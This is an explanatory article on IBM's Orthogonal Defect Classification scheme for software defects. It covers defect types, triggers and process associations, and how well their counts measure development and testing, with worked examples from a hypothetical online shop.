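# Orthogonal Defect Classification and whether failure categories can be measured, in software and in learned models

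## What problem was Orthogonal Defect Classification meant to solve?

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) is a scheme for sorting the defects that people find while developing, testing and using software. Whoever handles a defect picks a value for it from each of a few short, fixed lists, and the number of defects under each value serves as a measurement of how development and testing are going. "Orthogonal" means that the values on a list do not overlap, so only one fits any given defect. Ram Chillarege, Inderpal Bhandari and colleagues at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center published the scheme in 1992 in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*. In 2026 the paper won a prize for influential older work in dependable computing. The citation, IFIP Working Group 10.4's *Winner of the 2026 Jean Claude Laprie Award*, lists IBM, Nortel and Motorola among the companies that used the scheme and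 adds that machine-learning researchers have recently drawn on its structure. Learned models, which machine learning produces, are systems whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Whether ODC can be useful for them depends on what it needed to work for ordinary software, beginning with a definition of a defect.

### Defects, failures and the stages of development

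A failure is incorrect behavior by running software, such as stopping unexpectedly or printing the wrong balance. A defect is a flaw in the product that needs correction. Textbooks distinguish the fault in the code, the error it produces inside the running system, and the failure that a user sees. In *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control*, Chillarege observed that working developers blur these terms, and that arguments over what counts as a defect rarely end because one can always trace the causes a step further back. He therefore defined a defect as a necessary change. Under this definition, a defect exists if someone judges that the product has to change, even if nobody ever changes it.

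This requires something fixed to change, so Chillarege supposed that at some moment the people on a project agree that a requirement, a design or a piece of code is finished, and so freeze a record of what they intend. Any later change to that record is a defect. This definition is practical because changes leave a trace and people can count them, but the count depends on what an organisation chooses to record. By Chillarege's own figures, defects per thousand lines of code can range from 10 to 90, depending on what one counts.

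Defects and failures do not correspond one to one. A single defect can make the software fail for many customers, and IBM's service staff searched a database of symptoms to check whether a new complaint came from a known defect. A customer's call about a difficult installation may also lead to no change in the product. A large share of defects never cause a failure because colleagues find them by reading the code without running it. Chillarege put the typical yield of this practice, called code inspection, at 40% to 60% of all defects.

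The people who find defects do so at different points in a product's life. The usual stages are these.

| Stage | What people do | How defects come to light |
|---|---|---|
| High-level design | Decide which functions the product offers and how its parts fit together | Reviewers read the design documents |
| Low-level design | Work out how each part will do its job | Reviewers read the detailed design |
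| Coding | Write the program | Colleagues inspect the code |
| Unit test | Run one part by itself | Test cases fail |
| Function test | Check that the assembled parts supply the promised functions | Test cases fail |
| System test | Run the whole product under conditions like a customer's | The product fails under load or on real hardware |
| Field use | Customers run the released product | Customers report problems |

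In real projects, stages overlap, several releases may be under way at once, and different organisations may handle different stages. Developers also introduce errors at every stage, including the last. IBM used the term "PE APAR" for the report it opened when a fix sent to customers turned out to contain a defect of its own. A defect found in system test might therefore come from a design decision made two years earlier or from a repair made the week before, and the date on which a tester found it is not enough to tell which.

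### Counting defects, and studying them one at a time

Around 1990 a development manager at IBM had two established ways of learning from defects. One was to count them. Software reliability growth models date from the early 1970s, when, according to Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, Jelinski and Moranda, Shooman, and Coutinho did the pioneering work. An analyst plots the total number of defects found so far against time and fits a curve to the points. In one common model the expected total by time t is

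μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number of defects that testers would find if they went on forever, and b sets how fast they find them. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens as it nears a. If the best fit gives a = 1,000 and the testers have found 800 defects, the analyst estimates that 200 remain. A second common model, μ(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)), has an S shape. Defects come slowly while testers get to know the product, then quickly, then slowly again. The point at which the curve stops steepening and begins to level off is its inflection.

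Chillarege granted that some of these models are quite accurate once analysts have calibrated them, that is, tuned them to data from earlier projects. Tian (2005), in *Software Quality Engineering*, lists accuracy among their problems. Both say the estimates come too late. An analyst needs a lot of test results before the fit is informative, and by then the design is long finished and expensive to change.

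The models also treat all defects alike, so a missing function and a mistyped constant each add one to the total. Because pooling defects can hide problems, Ray, Bhandari and Chillarege (1992) proposed modelling each type separately in *Reliability growth for typed defects*.

One IBM project shows why a defect count alone is not enough for a manager. Chillarege described a major operating system component, several tens of thousands of lines long, in which testing uncovered about 800 defects. Almost half of them appeared in the last six or seven months, during what was mostly system test, when the product should have been stabilising. The curve on the chart appears to flatten at the end only because testing stopped there. Partway through those months, the rate of new defects alarmed the development organisation, and the project plainly needed more people to test and repair. But the organisation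 could not tell from the count whether to test harder or go back and review the design, which are very different ways to spend the money.

The other established method was causal analysis, in which people who knew the product examined defects one at a time and asked why each had happened. IBM organised this work as the Defect Prevention Process, which *Applications of defect prevention in software development* (Mays, 1990) describes. A team met to identify the root causes of errors and suggest ways to prevent them, and a separate action team carried out the suggestions. A kickoff meeting at the start of each stage passed the lessons on to the developers, and staff kept data on the whole process. Typical remedies included checklists, lists of common errors and better tools.

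Unlike growth models, causal analysis can begin at any stage, and developers learn from it what to do differently. Chillarege reported that IBM and others had found it very effective at reducing errors, and that the rewards justified the considerable expense. But in a large project, he wrote, it is "akin to studying the ocean floor with a microscope". If a team spent half an hour on each of the 800 defects in the operating-system component, every participant would spend 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in meetings. The team would then have 800 prose explanations, each in its own terms, and no obvious way to add them up or compare them with those from an earlier period.

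Much work lay between these extremes. Researchers had related the number of defects to the complexity of the code, and a standards committee of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, had drafted a classification of software errors in 1987. Chillarege thought most of these efforts were isolated. He argued that engineers can control a process only when they know which inputs produce which outputs and can measure both with little effort. Collecting many measures in the hope that a few will explain something does not meet that standard.

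### What IBM put in the gap

ODC records a little of the meaning that causal analysis extracts, in a form that people can count. The programmer who repairs a defect classifies the correction as one of eight defect types, such as function, assignment or checking. Someone also records the trigger, which is the condition or activity that made the defect surface. Chillarege and colleagues found that this takes from less than a minute to four minutes per defect, depending on the tracking system. At four minutes each, 800 defects take about 53 hours of one person's time, compared with 400 hours for a whole team in the example above.

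In return, the developers were to get faster feedback. Since the same list applies in design review, code inspection and every test, they can compare the mix of defects as soon as any two stages are complete, without waiting for the end of testing. Chillarege (1996), in the handbook chapter *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, described the aim as keeping some of the detail of qualitative analysis while requiring as little effort as quantitative methods. Chillarege and colleagues proposed using the counts to find where defects cluster, so that the causal-analysis team could focus its meetings there. IBM did not intend the scheme to replace causal analysis.

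The idea came out of a study published a year earlier. Chillarege, Kao and Condit (1991), in *Defect type and its impact on the growth curve*, sorted defects from an operating-system project by type and found that one type, initialization defects, was strongly related to the inflection in the growth curve. The mix of types also pointed to process problems that the developers, looking back, agreed they had had. The study's abstract describes only "possible" cause and effect relationships and calls it plausible that others exist. The 1992 paper goes further, saying that the study demonstrated a measurable cause-effect relationship. One project examined in hindsight is weak evidence for that claim, but it was reason enough to try the idea on live projects. The first pilots ran at IBM's Mid-Hudson Valley Programming Lab, where the development manager, Lip Lim, took up the idea. Joint work with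 the Santa Teresa Lab extended the scheme to design, and the lab's director, Tom Furey, helped move it into production.

Chillarege and colleagues asked for three groups of data about defects:

- Causes. This group holds the defect type and the trigger.
- Effects. IBM already graded the severity of each defect from 1 to 4, and it sorted the impact of field problems on customers under seven headings: capability, usability, performance, reliability, installability, maintainability and documentation. Quantities that analysts calculate afterwards, such as the number of defects per thousand lines or the growth curve itself, belong here too.
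- Sub-populations. These are facts that let an analyst divide the defects into groups and compare them, for instance by project, team, process or tool. The list has no natural end.

Suppose a program crashes when a customer submits an empty form, and the programmer fixes it by adding a test for empty input. The record lists the defect's type as checking, its trigger as a boundary condition, and its effects as a severity of 2 and an impact on reliability. It also names the product, the release and the team. One such record is of little use, but with a few hundred, an analyst can ask whether checking defects are more common in one team's code than in another's, or whether they hurt customers more than other types do.

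The programmer records the nature of the repair, so the word "causes" overstates what the data contain. Inferring a cause, such as hurried design work, from that record requires separate support.

### When is a category operational?

Many companies have drawn up their own lists of defect categories. Freimut, Denger and Ketterer (2005), who designed a scheme for engine-control software at Bosch, describe the usual problems with such lists in *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification*: people do not know what the values mean ("to me everything is a logic defect"), more than one value fits the same defect, or the final analysis is inconclusive. Avoiding these problems is a fair test of any scheme, whether for software defects or for the failures of a learned model. We can call a category operational if it has a stated procedure for assigning cases to it,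 different people who follow the procedure assign cases alike, and the counts support an inference that someone can check.

The assignment procedure has to specify what to look at and how to decide. To assign a defect type in ODC, the programmer looks at the correction and picks the value that describes it. Everyone understands a category such as "careless work", but it fails this requirement because nobody has specified what in the record would show carelessness.

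To find out whether people agree on how to classify defects, one gives the same defects to several of them separately and compares their answers. Chillarege and colleagues had reasons to expect agreement, since their lists were short, the values were distinct, and the programmer was describing work that he or she had just completed. They also admitted that classification always involves some subjectivity. Good design makes agreement more likely, but the comparison is still needed, because two readers may disagree on every third case even when a definition seems clear to its author.

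Suppose a large share of the defects found in system test require design changes, and an analyst infers that the design work was weak. Others can check this inference without the classification by examining the design documents, asking the designers what happened, or holding another design review. If the design proves sound, the inference was wrong. People can agree on how to classify defects even when the categories don't support this kind of inference. For example, testers could easily sort defects by the day of the week they were found, with little disagreement, but a manager would learn nothing about the design from the totals.

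## What puts a defect in one category rather than another, and when is a new category added?

After repairing a defect, a programmer chooses its type by comparing the repair with a short list of definitions. Chillarege and colleagues defined eight types in 1992.

| Defect type | What the repair does |
|---|---|
| Function | Adds or changes a significant capability, a user interface, an interface to other products or to hardware, or a data structure that the whole program shares. It should require a formal design change |
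| Interface | Corrects the way one component, module or device driver communicates with another, for instance the values that a call passes |
| Checking | Adds or corrects the logic that validates data before the program uses it |
| Assignment | Changes a few lines of code, such as those that give a data structure its starting values |
| Timing/serialization | Improves the management of shared or real-time resources |
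| Build/package/merge | Corrects a mistake in the code library, in the management of changes or in version control |
| Documentation | Corrects publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | Rewrites a procedure or a local data structure to make it correct or efficient, with no need for a design change |

Along with the type, the programmer records whether something was missing or incorrect. Later versions of the scheme treat this as a separate attribute called the qualifier. *System and Process for Automatic Calculation of Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) Fields*, an IBM patent application (Bellucci and Portaluri, 2010), includes a third value, extraneous, for code that should not have been there.

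### Six defects in an online shop

Suppose a small company writes the software for an online shop.

The program counts the items in each basket but never resets the counter to zero for a new order, so the second customer of the day also pays for the first customer's shirts. The programmer adds `count = 0`. This repair supplies a starting value, so the defect's type is "assignment" and its qualifier is "missing". If the program had set the counter to 1 and the programmer had changed it to 0, the qualifier would be "incorrect".

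Another customer orders minus three shirts, and the shop ends up owing him money. The programmer adds a line that rejects any quantity below one. This change is also tiny, but its type is "checking" because the new line validates a value before the program uses it. The qualifier is again "missing".

The payment module takes prices in pence, but the shop program passes them in pounds, so a £20 shirt is sold for 20p. The programmer corrects the value in the call. This is an interface defect, with the qualifier "incorrect", because the value passes between two components that use different units for it, although one could argue for assignment because a value was wrong.

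Two customers order the last shirt in the same second. The program reads the stock as one for both orders and accepts both. The programmer fixes this by making the program lock the stock record, so that no other order can read or change it until the current one is complete. The defect's type is timing/serialization, with the qualifier "missing".

A shop promised that customers could return part of an order, but its program can only cancel whole orders. To fix this, the developers revise the design, add a screen and change the order record that every part of the program uses. ODC classifies this as a function defect, with the qualifier "missing," whether a reviewer noticed the gap in the design document or a tester found it two years later.

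The boundary between checking and algorithm is harder. One routine works out the average postage per parcel:

`average = total_postage / parcels`

An order made up entirely of emailed gift vouchers has no parcels, so the program divides by zero and stops. If the programmer adds a test that returns zero when there are no parcels, the defect type is "checking, missing". If a colleague instead rewrites the routine to keep a running average that starts at zero, so that it never divides when there are no parcels, the type is "algorithm, incorrect". ODC classifies the repair, so both classifications are right even though the failure and the faulty line are the same. Two teams that make identical mistakes but usually repair them differently will therefore report different counts.

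Suppose the programmer adds the test and then fifteen lines that calculate a handling fee for vouchers. The 1992 definitions would support either type. Falessi and Cantone, in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, reproduce the definitions from a later version of the scheme, 5.11. These favour checking, because the entry for that type allows for extra code, such as a loop or a branch, as a consequence of the check. Bellucci and Portaluri wanted software to assign the type from the number of changed lines, with checking for fewer than five and algorithm for five to 25. Their rule would make this repair an algorithm defect. Everyone who counts the lines will get the same number, but one programmer may write a test on two lines and another on six. It seems more sensible to ask whether the extra lines only dispose of the bad value or calculate something the shop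 needs. Here they calculate a fee, so algorithm is the better answer. The definitions don't include this tie-break, though, and careful programmers could disagree.

### Why the repair and not the origin

A manager usually wants to know at which stage the work went wrong. It would seem simpler to ask the programmer directly, and some classifications include a field for this, such as "where injected?".

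Chillarege and colleagues rejected this question because, they argued, a programmer can answer it only by stepping back from the repair and guessing, and guesses vary a great deal in accuracy. They thought the answers made a good opinion survey but not a measurement. In the case of the price in pence, one programmer might blame the designer for leaving out the unit, another the coder for not reading the payment module's manual, and a third whoever last changed the module, but all three could agree that the repair changed a value in a call.

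They also objected that answers to "where injected?" are specific to one organisation's process and do not carry over to another with different stages. The question also fails when the process is poorly defined, or when managers change it mid-project to get out of trouble, which is when they most need the information.

The alternative is what Chillarege and colleagues call a semantic classification, one based on the meaning of the repair. "Interface" is not the name of a stage, so somebody has to link each type to the stages it points to, and then learn from experience what mix of types is normal for a given process. Chillarege and colleagues accepted this calibration work because their method goes from repair to stage indirectly.

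Semantic classification is plausibly the more accurate of the two, but the 1992 paper contains no trial in which programmers classified the same defects both ways. The definitions also still require some conjecture. A function defect should require a formal design change and an algorithm defect should not, so a programmer at a company with no formal design procedure has to imagine whether a formal change would have been necessary. This fits poorly with the authors' description of the classification as invariant to process.

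In *A Framework to Evaluate Defect Taxonomies*, Vallespir, Grazioli and Herbert compared ODC with five other schemes and found that none of them recorded the stage at which a defect was injected. They considered this a gap because the information could help a company prevent similar defects in later projects. A company could record the injection stage alongside the ODC classification, as long as it treated the stage as an opinion.

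Because ODC determines a defect's type from its repair, one can understand the defect's real nature only after somebody has fixed the code, as Falessi and Cantone point out. IBM training slides accordingly assign the trigger to the tester who reports the defect, and the type and qualifier to the developer who fixes it. A defect that the team decides not to fix never gets a type this way, even though it still counts as a defect under Chillarege's definition of a defect as a necessary change.

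### Two conditions on the list

For the counts to be informative as well as consistent, Chillarege and colleagues laid down two conditions, which they called necessary and sufficient.

The necessary condition is a semantic classification whose classes relate to the development process in a way that can explain the product's progress through it. If function defects were as common late in testing when the design was sound as when it was poor, a high count of them at that stage would be no evidence about the design.

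The sufficient condition is that the values form a spanning set over the process. The term comes from linear algebra, where a set of vectors spans a space if every point in the space is a combination of them. For defect types, the condition combines two requirements without distinguishing them. Every defect must fit some type, and every stage of the process must have some type that points to it. A list can meet one requirement and fail the other. Function, algorithm and assignment might together cover high-level design, low-level design and coding, but a programmer who corrected the installation manual would have no type to choose. Adding "other" to the list would give every defect a type, but a manager couldn't tell from the "other" defects which stage to examine.

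### What "orthogonal" means here

In geometry, orthogonal axes are at right angles, and one can move along any of them without moving along the others. Chillarege and colleagues compared a classified defect to a point located by its x, y and z coordinates. The comparison suits the attributes of a defect, with type as one axis and trigger as another. But when they explain what orthogonality does for the person classifying, they mean that the values of a single attribute are distinct and mutually exclusive. Function and checking are both defect types, so they would be two positions on the same axis.

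Vallespir and colleagues distinguish mutually exclusive values from orthogonal attributes, and say ODC has both. They call attributes orthogonal if choosing a value for one does not restrict the choices for another. The attributes in an older Hewlett-Packard scheme are not orthogonal, because the value chosen for a defect's origin determines which types are available.

Neither property is statistical independence. Two attributes are statistically independent if knowing the value of one does not change the odds on the other, and in real ODC data type and trigger are far from independent. In *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data*, Saraiya, Lohner and Baik cross-tabulated type and trigger for defects from a Motorola organisation, using records that a team of experienced engineers had verified. Concurrency was the trigger for 10% of all defects but for 44% of timing defects, which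 made up 12% of the total. If type and trigger were independent, about 1.2% of all defects would have been timing defects triggered by concurrency. The actual share was about 5.3%.

Some correlation between defect type and trigger is to be expected. A missing lock, for example, does its damage when two things happen at once, so concurrent use is the natural way to expose it. Saraiya and colleagues used the correlation to check classifications. They rated each combination of type and trigger as having a low, medium or high probability, so that an engineer who entered an improbable pair could recheck it. They warned engineers not to change an answer merely because it was improbable. Such changes would strengthen the correlation in the data even though the defects were the same.

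ODC would be useless if defect type were independent of everything else. The mix of types would differ between design review and system test only by chance, so nobody could use it to judge how far development had progressed.

Falessi and Cantone use "orthogonality" in yet another sense, to mean the percentage of people who give a defect exactly one type instead of two or none. Everyone could confidently choose one type and still disagree about which. Saraiya and colleagues report that practitioners often challenge the "orthogonality" of ODC, but it is hard to know which sense they mean. The complaint would identify a real fault if it meant that definitions overlap, but not if it meant that attributes are correlated.

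### From five types to eight, and then to seven

The list has changed at least twice.

| First pilot | 1992 | Version 5.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Function | Function/class/object |
| Checking | Checking | Checking |
| Assignment | Assignment | Assignment/initialization |
| Initialization | No separate type | Joined with assignment |
| Documentation | Documentation | Absent |
| | Interface | Interface/O-O messages |
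| | Algorithm | Algorithm/method |
| | Timing/serialization | Timing/serialization |
| | Build/package/merge | Absent |
| | | Relationship |

Even the original five defect types took a few attempts at classification to arrive at. Chillarege and colleagues attributed the growth to eight types to the move from a proof of concept to production. The software in the first pilot did one thing at a time, so it had no concurrency defects to fix. The build/package/merge type was added to cover the mechanics of large projects. The researchers also allowed types to be merged if they point to the same stage of the process and nobody wants the extra detail. Timing and algorithm defects both relate to detailed design, but a team struggling with concurrency would have good reason to keep them separate.

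These remarks suggest that a type should be added when programmers start doing a kind of repair that the list lacks, and that types should be merged when the distinction no longer helps anyone find the stage at fault. The paper offers this as a description of experience so far, and does not specify how many ill-fitting defects justify a new type or who decides.

The history only partly fits the rule. Interface and algorithm were also added in 1992, but neither kind of repair is likely to have been new, since the first pilot dealt with an operating system. Programmers had presumably been classifying such defects as function, checking or assignment. If so, the counts for those three types before and after the change are not comparable, even though their names stayed the same.

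Initialization was merged into the assignment type. The 1992 definition of assignment gives the initialization of data structures as its example, and the type's name in version 5.11 confirms the merger. Both kinds of repair are small corrections to code, so they plausibly point to the same stage. But the claim that nobody wanted the detail is odd, because the 1991 study by Chillarege and colleagues had linked initialization defects to the bend in the growth curve. The explanation was that errors early in a program's path stop testers from going further, so the defects behind them are found late. A wrong constant deep inside the program would not have this effect, so an analyst with only the merged count could not repeat the finding that started the scheme.

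The changes in version 5.11 reflect object-oriented programming, in which programmers bundle data with the procedures that act on it. Several types gained a second name to suit this style. The one new type, Relationship, covers problems with associations among procedures, data structures and objects. The IBM slides give the example of faulty inheritance, where one class of object wrongly takes over the properties of another. Hewlett-Packard (1999) already lists the same seven types, so the revision dates from 1999 or earlier. Chillarege and colleagues argued in 1992 that only so many distinct things are possible when someone fixes a defect, "given the programming paradigm". The revision fits that argument well, since it added a type after the paradigm changed.

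It is less clear what happened to the build and documentation types. Most likely, they were replaced by another attribute, the target, which records what kind of thing the developer corrected. Hewlett-Packard lists its values as requirements, design and code. Moving documentation out of the type list would make sense, because "documentation" describes what was repaired, not what kind of defect it had. A manual can lack a warning or contain a wrong number, just as code can. But Hewlett-Packard's three targets include no obvious place for a manual or a build script, so a company that used only those values would have to force such defects into another category or leave them out.

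Many users did not follow the revision. The Motorola data from 2006 still include the build and documentation types and lack the relationship type. A table from Idaho National Laboratory includes both documentation and relationship. Documentation accounts for 107 of the table's 375 defects from design review, or 29%, but only 12 of the 2,464 from testing. Two organisations could therefore report quite different distributions of defect types from design review simply because only one had kept the documentation type.

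Sometimes a category keeps its name but its definition changes. The IBM slides, which are in Chinese and date from 2007, explain checking as code that someone has not properly checked in. The 1992 list would class that as a version-control problem, under build/package/merge. For interface, the slides use a word that normally refers to what the user sees on the screen, which the 1992 definitions put under function. Developers who learned the types from these slides alone could agree with each other perfectly and still produce counts that differed in meaning from those based on the 1992 definitions.

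### Can a list under revision be spanning?

If each pilot led to a new list, the old one presumably did not span. Chillarege and colleagues conceded that they could not guarantee in advance that any one classification would be sufficient. They replied that experimental work proceeds by devising a measurement, checking the inferences against what people on the project know, and improving the measurement with what is learned from the pilots. They added that the original five types had been detailed enough to explain why the first project was in trouble, and that function and assignment kept their links to the process throughout the revisions. Eighteen years later, Chillarege's *ODC Properties* (2010) still described the scheme as extensible and its design as "fine tuned over time".

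The reply is reasonable for a new instrument. Each version of the list is in effect a hypothesis that every repair will fit one of its types. However many projects a version has fit, the next could still refute it. The additions of 1992 were also less disruptive than a complete redesign would have been, since analysts could still track whether function defects were declining.

But the scheme gives an experimenter little way to notice that the hypothesis has failed. Suppose the shop's search page is slow and the developers fix it by renting a larger server. None of the eight types describes that repair. The developer has to pick one anyway, perhaps algorithm because it covers efficiency, and an analyst reading the counts can't tell this defect from any other algorithm defect. Vallespir and colleagues rated the values of five of the six schemes, including ODC, as only apparently complete. The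 exception was a list by the software-testing author Boris Beizer, which has a value for "others". Adding such a value would make any list complete, but it is also useful, because a growing number of "others" is a sign that the list needs another type.

Falessi and Cantone came close to testing whether ODC is missing a defect type. Students in their experiment could leave a defect unclassified if they were unsure, and the researchers treated the blanks as a reason to clarify IBM's definitions or improve the students' training. But the researchers had planted the defects themselves, using the ODC types as their guide, so a blank could hardly reveal a missing type. They also left out timing defects because the students had not yet studied concurrency. To find a missing type, researchers would have to give people defects from real projects, not selected to fit the list, and let them answer "none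 of these".

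## How do category counts become measurements of development and testing?

A manager who learns that 30% of this month's defects were function defects also needs some idea of what function defects imply about the work and what share is normal. Chillarege and colleagues addressed the first need with process associations, which link defect types to stages of development. Function defects point to high-level design, because a repair that requires a formal design change suggests that the design was wrong or incomplete. Timing defects point to low-level design, where developers decide how the parts of a program will share memory and devices. The link is the same whether a tester finds the defect in unit test or system test.

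The analyst then compares the stage a defect's type points to with the stage in which people found it. Reviewers are supposed to find function defects in a design review, so finding them there is partly good news. If people first find function defects in system test, everyone who checked the product earlier missed them.

### The expected rise and fall of each type

For each stage, the analyst divides the number of defects of each type by the total found in that stage. The resulting type distribution should change predictably from stage to stage if people design before they code and code before they test. Chillarege and colleagues illustrated this with four defect types.

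| Defect type | Expected share of the defects found | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Large in design review, very small by system test | Reviewers should find most gaps in the design |
| Assignment | Largest in unit test | Running one part by itself exposes small slips in its code |
| Interface | Largest when developers join the parts together | The parts exchange values for the first time |
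| Timing/serialization | Grows towards system test | The product runs on its real hardware for the first time |

An analyst can use these profiles to check whether a project's defects match its scheduled stage. If a product is in system test but its distribution of defect types looks like that of unit test, it probably entered system test too early. A defect type that is more or less common than expected also suggests which stage to examine.

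When Chillarege and colleagues published the scheme, IBM had been using it for only about a year, and they had no product with data from beginning to end, so they showed pairs of stages. In one example, the shares of function and interface defects fell between high-level and low-level design review, while the share of algorithm defects rose. In code inspection, function defects fell further, and assignment and checking defects rose. The researchers considered this healthy. In another example, interface defects were the largest group in both function test and system test, function test found few function defects, and assignment defects kept increasing even though code inspection or unit test should have caught them. The researchers considered this unhealthy. Both judgements fit the expected profiles, but without data from later stages the researchers couldn't show that the healthy trend led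 to a better product.

### An inference tree for function defects

Some defect types should peak more than once. Chillarege and colleagues recorded the expected peaks in a principal association table, which has a column for each defect type and a row for each stage at which people check the product. A dot marks a stage where the type's share of defects should peak. The function type has dots at high-level design inspection and function test. This makes sense because design inspectors read the plan for the product's functions and function testers try them.

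The researchers turned the function column into a tree of questions covering the two stages with dots and the next stage, system test. At each of the three stages, the analyst asks whether the share of function defects is high or low, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths. The following example shows one path with invented counts.

| Stage | Defects found | Function defects | Share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
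| High-level design inspection | 100 | 40 | 40% | High |
| Function test | 120 | 6 | 5% | Low |
| System test | 120 | 54 | 45% | High |

After the design inspection, the manager can't tell whether the design is poor or the inspectors were unusually thorough. If function test then finds few function defects, the designers may have corrected the design in response to the inspection, or the testers may have missed the defects that remained.

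The system test result distinguishes between these two possibilities. System testers found 54 function defects, nine times as many as the function testers had found. If the designers had corrected the design, most of those defects would not have been there. Chillarege and colleagues therefore infer from the high-low-high pattern that the design is still "exposed", meaning it still contains defects, and that function test probably did a poor job. They recommend revamping it.

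Suppose instead that system test had found only 6 function defects among 120. The path would then be high-low-low, probably because the inspectors found a weakness and the designers fixed it. Function test gives the same result on both paths, so the manager can't interpret that result until system test is done.

The inference about function test assumes that the 54 defects were already in the product when function testers examined it. They may not have been if a customer demanded new features between the two stages or developers delivered code late. An analyst can check when the faulty design or code entered the product, and whether any function test case exercised the 54 functions concerned.

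Chillarege and colleagues also developed algorithms that generate the trees and their inferences from the principal association table. A company with a different process only has to change the table. Anyone who disputes an inference can look up the dots in the table behind it, which is an advantage over a consultant's intuition. However, one misplaced dot would produce the same mistaken inference on every project.

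### What the first projects showed

A 1991 study by Chillarege and colleagues linked initialization defects to the inflection in an operating-system project's growth curve. Sub-groups with an above-average proportion of these defects had sharply inflected curves, which fitted an earlier theory that such errors hide other defects.

Suppose a program has 100 defects, and each week testers find a tenth of the remaining defects they can reach. If they can reach all of them, they find ten in the first week, nine in the second, and fewer each week after that. If a fault in the start-up code keeps them from reaching 80 of the defects for the first four weeks, they find only about two a week until developers repair it, then about nine in the fifth week. The running total then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off.

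A slow start can therefore mislead a manager who assumes that finding few defects means few exist. In the S-shaped growth model, the curve is steepest when testers have found only 1 − 2/e, or about 26%, of all the defects. If many of the early defects concern initialization, the manager has reason to suspect that the rest are still hidden. Chillarege and colleagues argued that developers with this information could have changed their test strategy.

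The 1991 finding is more persuasive than a correlation alone because it has a plausible mechanism. Still, the initialization defects may not have caused the slower start. For example, some groups might have had both more of these defects and a slower start because their code arrived late.

The pilot published in 1992 studied the operating-system component whose late surge of defects had alarmed its developers. The researchers divided the testing into four periods and classified a sample of defects from each. According to Chillarege, function defects made up between 10% and 20% of the defects in the first period, 25% in the second, about 30% in the third and about 50% in the last. This share should fall in a process that begins with design, so the project appeared, in his words, to be "growing backwards".

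The rising share of function defects suggests a problem in the design, which the count alone does not. The researchers therefore suggested that people who understood the design well review it again, rather than testing more intensively.

However, the researchers chose this pilot's component because they knew it had been difficult to develop, and they already knew the outcome when they interpreted the counts. They had no trouble-free project for comparison, so they couldn't say how often the share of function defects rises in projects that turn out well. Chillarege claimed that the data could have helped developers anticipate the trouble well before the final surge. But by the third period the share had reached only about 30%, and Chillarege and colleagues acknowledged that this rise might be normal, because function testing took place during that period.

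The project's post-mortem also complicates the choice of remedy. The project had slipped by several releases, key people had left, new people had revived it, and the requirements had kept changing. Since Chillarege counted necessary changes as defects, changing requirements could produce function defects even if the designers did their work well. A design review would have helped with the loss of experienced people but not with the changing requirements, which managers could have stopped only by agreeing on a final list. The defect types pointed to the early stages of the work, but the analyst had to learn from people on the project what had gone wrong there.

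### Triggers as a measurement of testing

An analyst uses defect types to judge how the product is developing, and triggers to judge how well people are checking it. A trigger differs from a symptom. If a shop's website crashes when thousands of customers log in for a sale, the crash is the symptom and the heavy load is the trigger. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) points out that the same trigger can lead to many symptoms, such as a crash, an endless wait or a wrong answer.

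System testers try to reproduce the conditions that customers will create, so the distribution of triggers in system test should ideally resemble that in field use. If customers' failures mostly occur under heavy load but testers rarely find defects that way, the testers are probably not loading the system enough. A company can make this comparison using failures from the first few customers who receive the product and improve its test plan before general release.

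The idea of a trigger comes from a study of MVS, an IBM mainframe operating system. In *Software defects and their impact on system availability*, Sullivan and Chillarege (1991) compared ordinary defects reported between 1986 and 1989 with "overlays", which corrupt a program's memory. Service staff considered overlays particularly hard to find and fix, and Sullivan and Chillarege found that overlays had, on average, a much higher impact than other defects.

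Chillarege and colleagues reported that timing had triggered only 12.4% of storage-corruption defects, though many people at the time believed it was the main trigger. Boundary conditions dominated. A boundary condition is a case at the edge of what a program should handle, such as an empty list or a full table. The researchers concluded that inspecting the code with boundary conditions in mind would find many more storage-corruption defects, for the same cost or less, than testing the system on many hardware configurations, which is the obvious way to find timing problems.

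The count is good evidence against the common belief about failures in the field, but weaker evidence about how to spend the testing budget, because customers encounter only the defects that testers missed. If IBM was already testing MVS on many machines, its testers may have removed most of the timing defects before release, and the 12.4% could rise if that testing stopped. To compare the two methods, IBM would have had to count how many defects each one found per hour of work.

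Chillarege and colleagues also compared about three years of field reports for two IBM database products, DB2 and IMS. Most of the DB2 triggers involved stress or workload, while the IMS triggers were spread much more evenly. They suggested that DB2, the younger product, was running in more new environments, while IMS had a stable set of uses. The mix of defect types also differed, with a smaller share of function defects in IMS. Age is a plausible explanation, but the products may differ in many other ways.

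Chillarege and Bassin followed a single operating system for two years after release, which gives better evidence about the effect of time. They read and classified 2,770 faults reported by customers. Different triggers peaked at different times:

- Failures during start-up, failures involving documentation and failures of backward compatibility, meaning compatibility with earlier versions, tended to appear early.
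- Failures of lateral compatibility, which arise when the product works with other current products, peaked almost a year later.
- Failures under heavy load did not appear until the second year, and failures from hardware changes were most likely well into it.

A test manager who looked only at the first three months of field use would therefore get an incomplete picture of how customers eventually use the product. The result also casts some doubt on the explanation for DB2, because heavy load was a late trigger in this product, not a sign that the product was new.

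Chillarege and Bassin associated the triggers of only 720 of the 2,770 faults (26%) with system test. They associated the rest with review, inspection or function test, and concluded that about three quarters of the faults had escaped those earlier activities. That figure depends on which activity they assigned each trigger to. For example, they assigned lateral compatibility to review and inspection, but thought that many of these failures involved products that probably weren't available when the operating system was being tested. Reviewers might have anticipated some of those problems, but they could hardly have checked compatibility with products that weren't available.

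### Finding a gap in a design review

People can also use triggers during development. In a design review, the trigger records what the reviewer was considering when they noticed the defect. Some triggers require more experience than others. Chillarege and colleagues judged that a reviewer could check a document's details without much knowledge of the product. Checking backward compatibility takes experience with the product, and checking lateral compatibility also takes knowledge of other products.

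One product in their pilots interacted heavily with other products, but its design reviewers had found no interface defects through the lateral compatibility trigger. The researchers wrote that this could mean either excellent development or a deficient review. They then checked the reviewers' skills and found that the team lacked experience across products. The organisation started a second design review, which the researchers assessed using the same triggers. When a code inspection found few defects through the concurrency or compatibility triggers, experienced members of the organisation inspected the code again.

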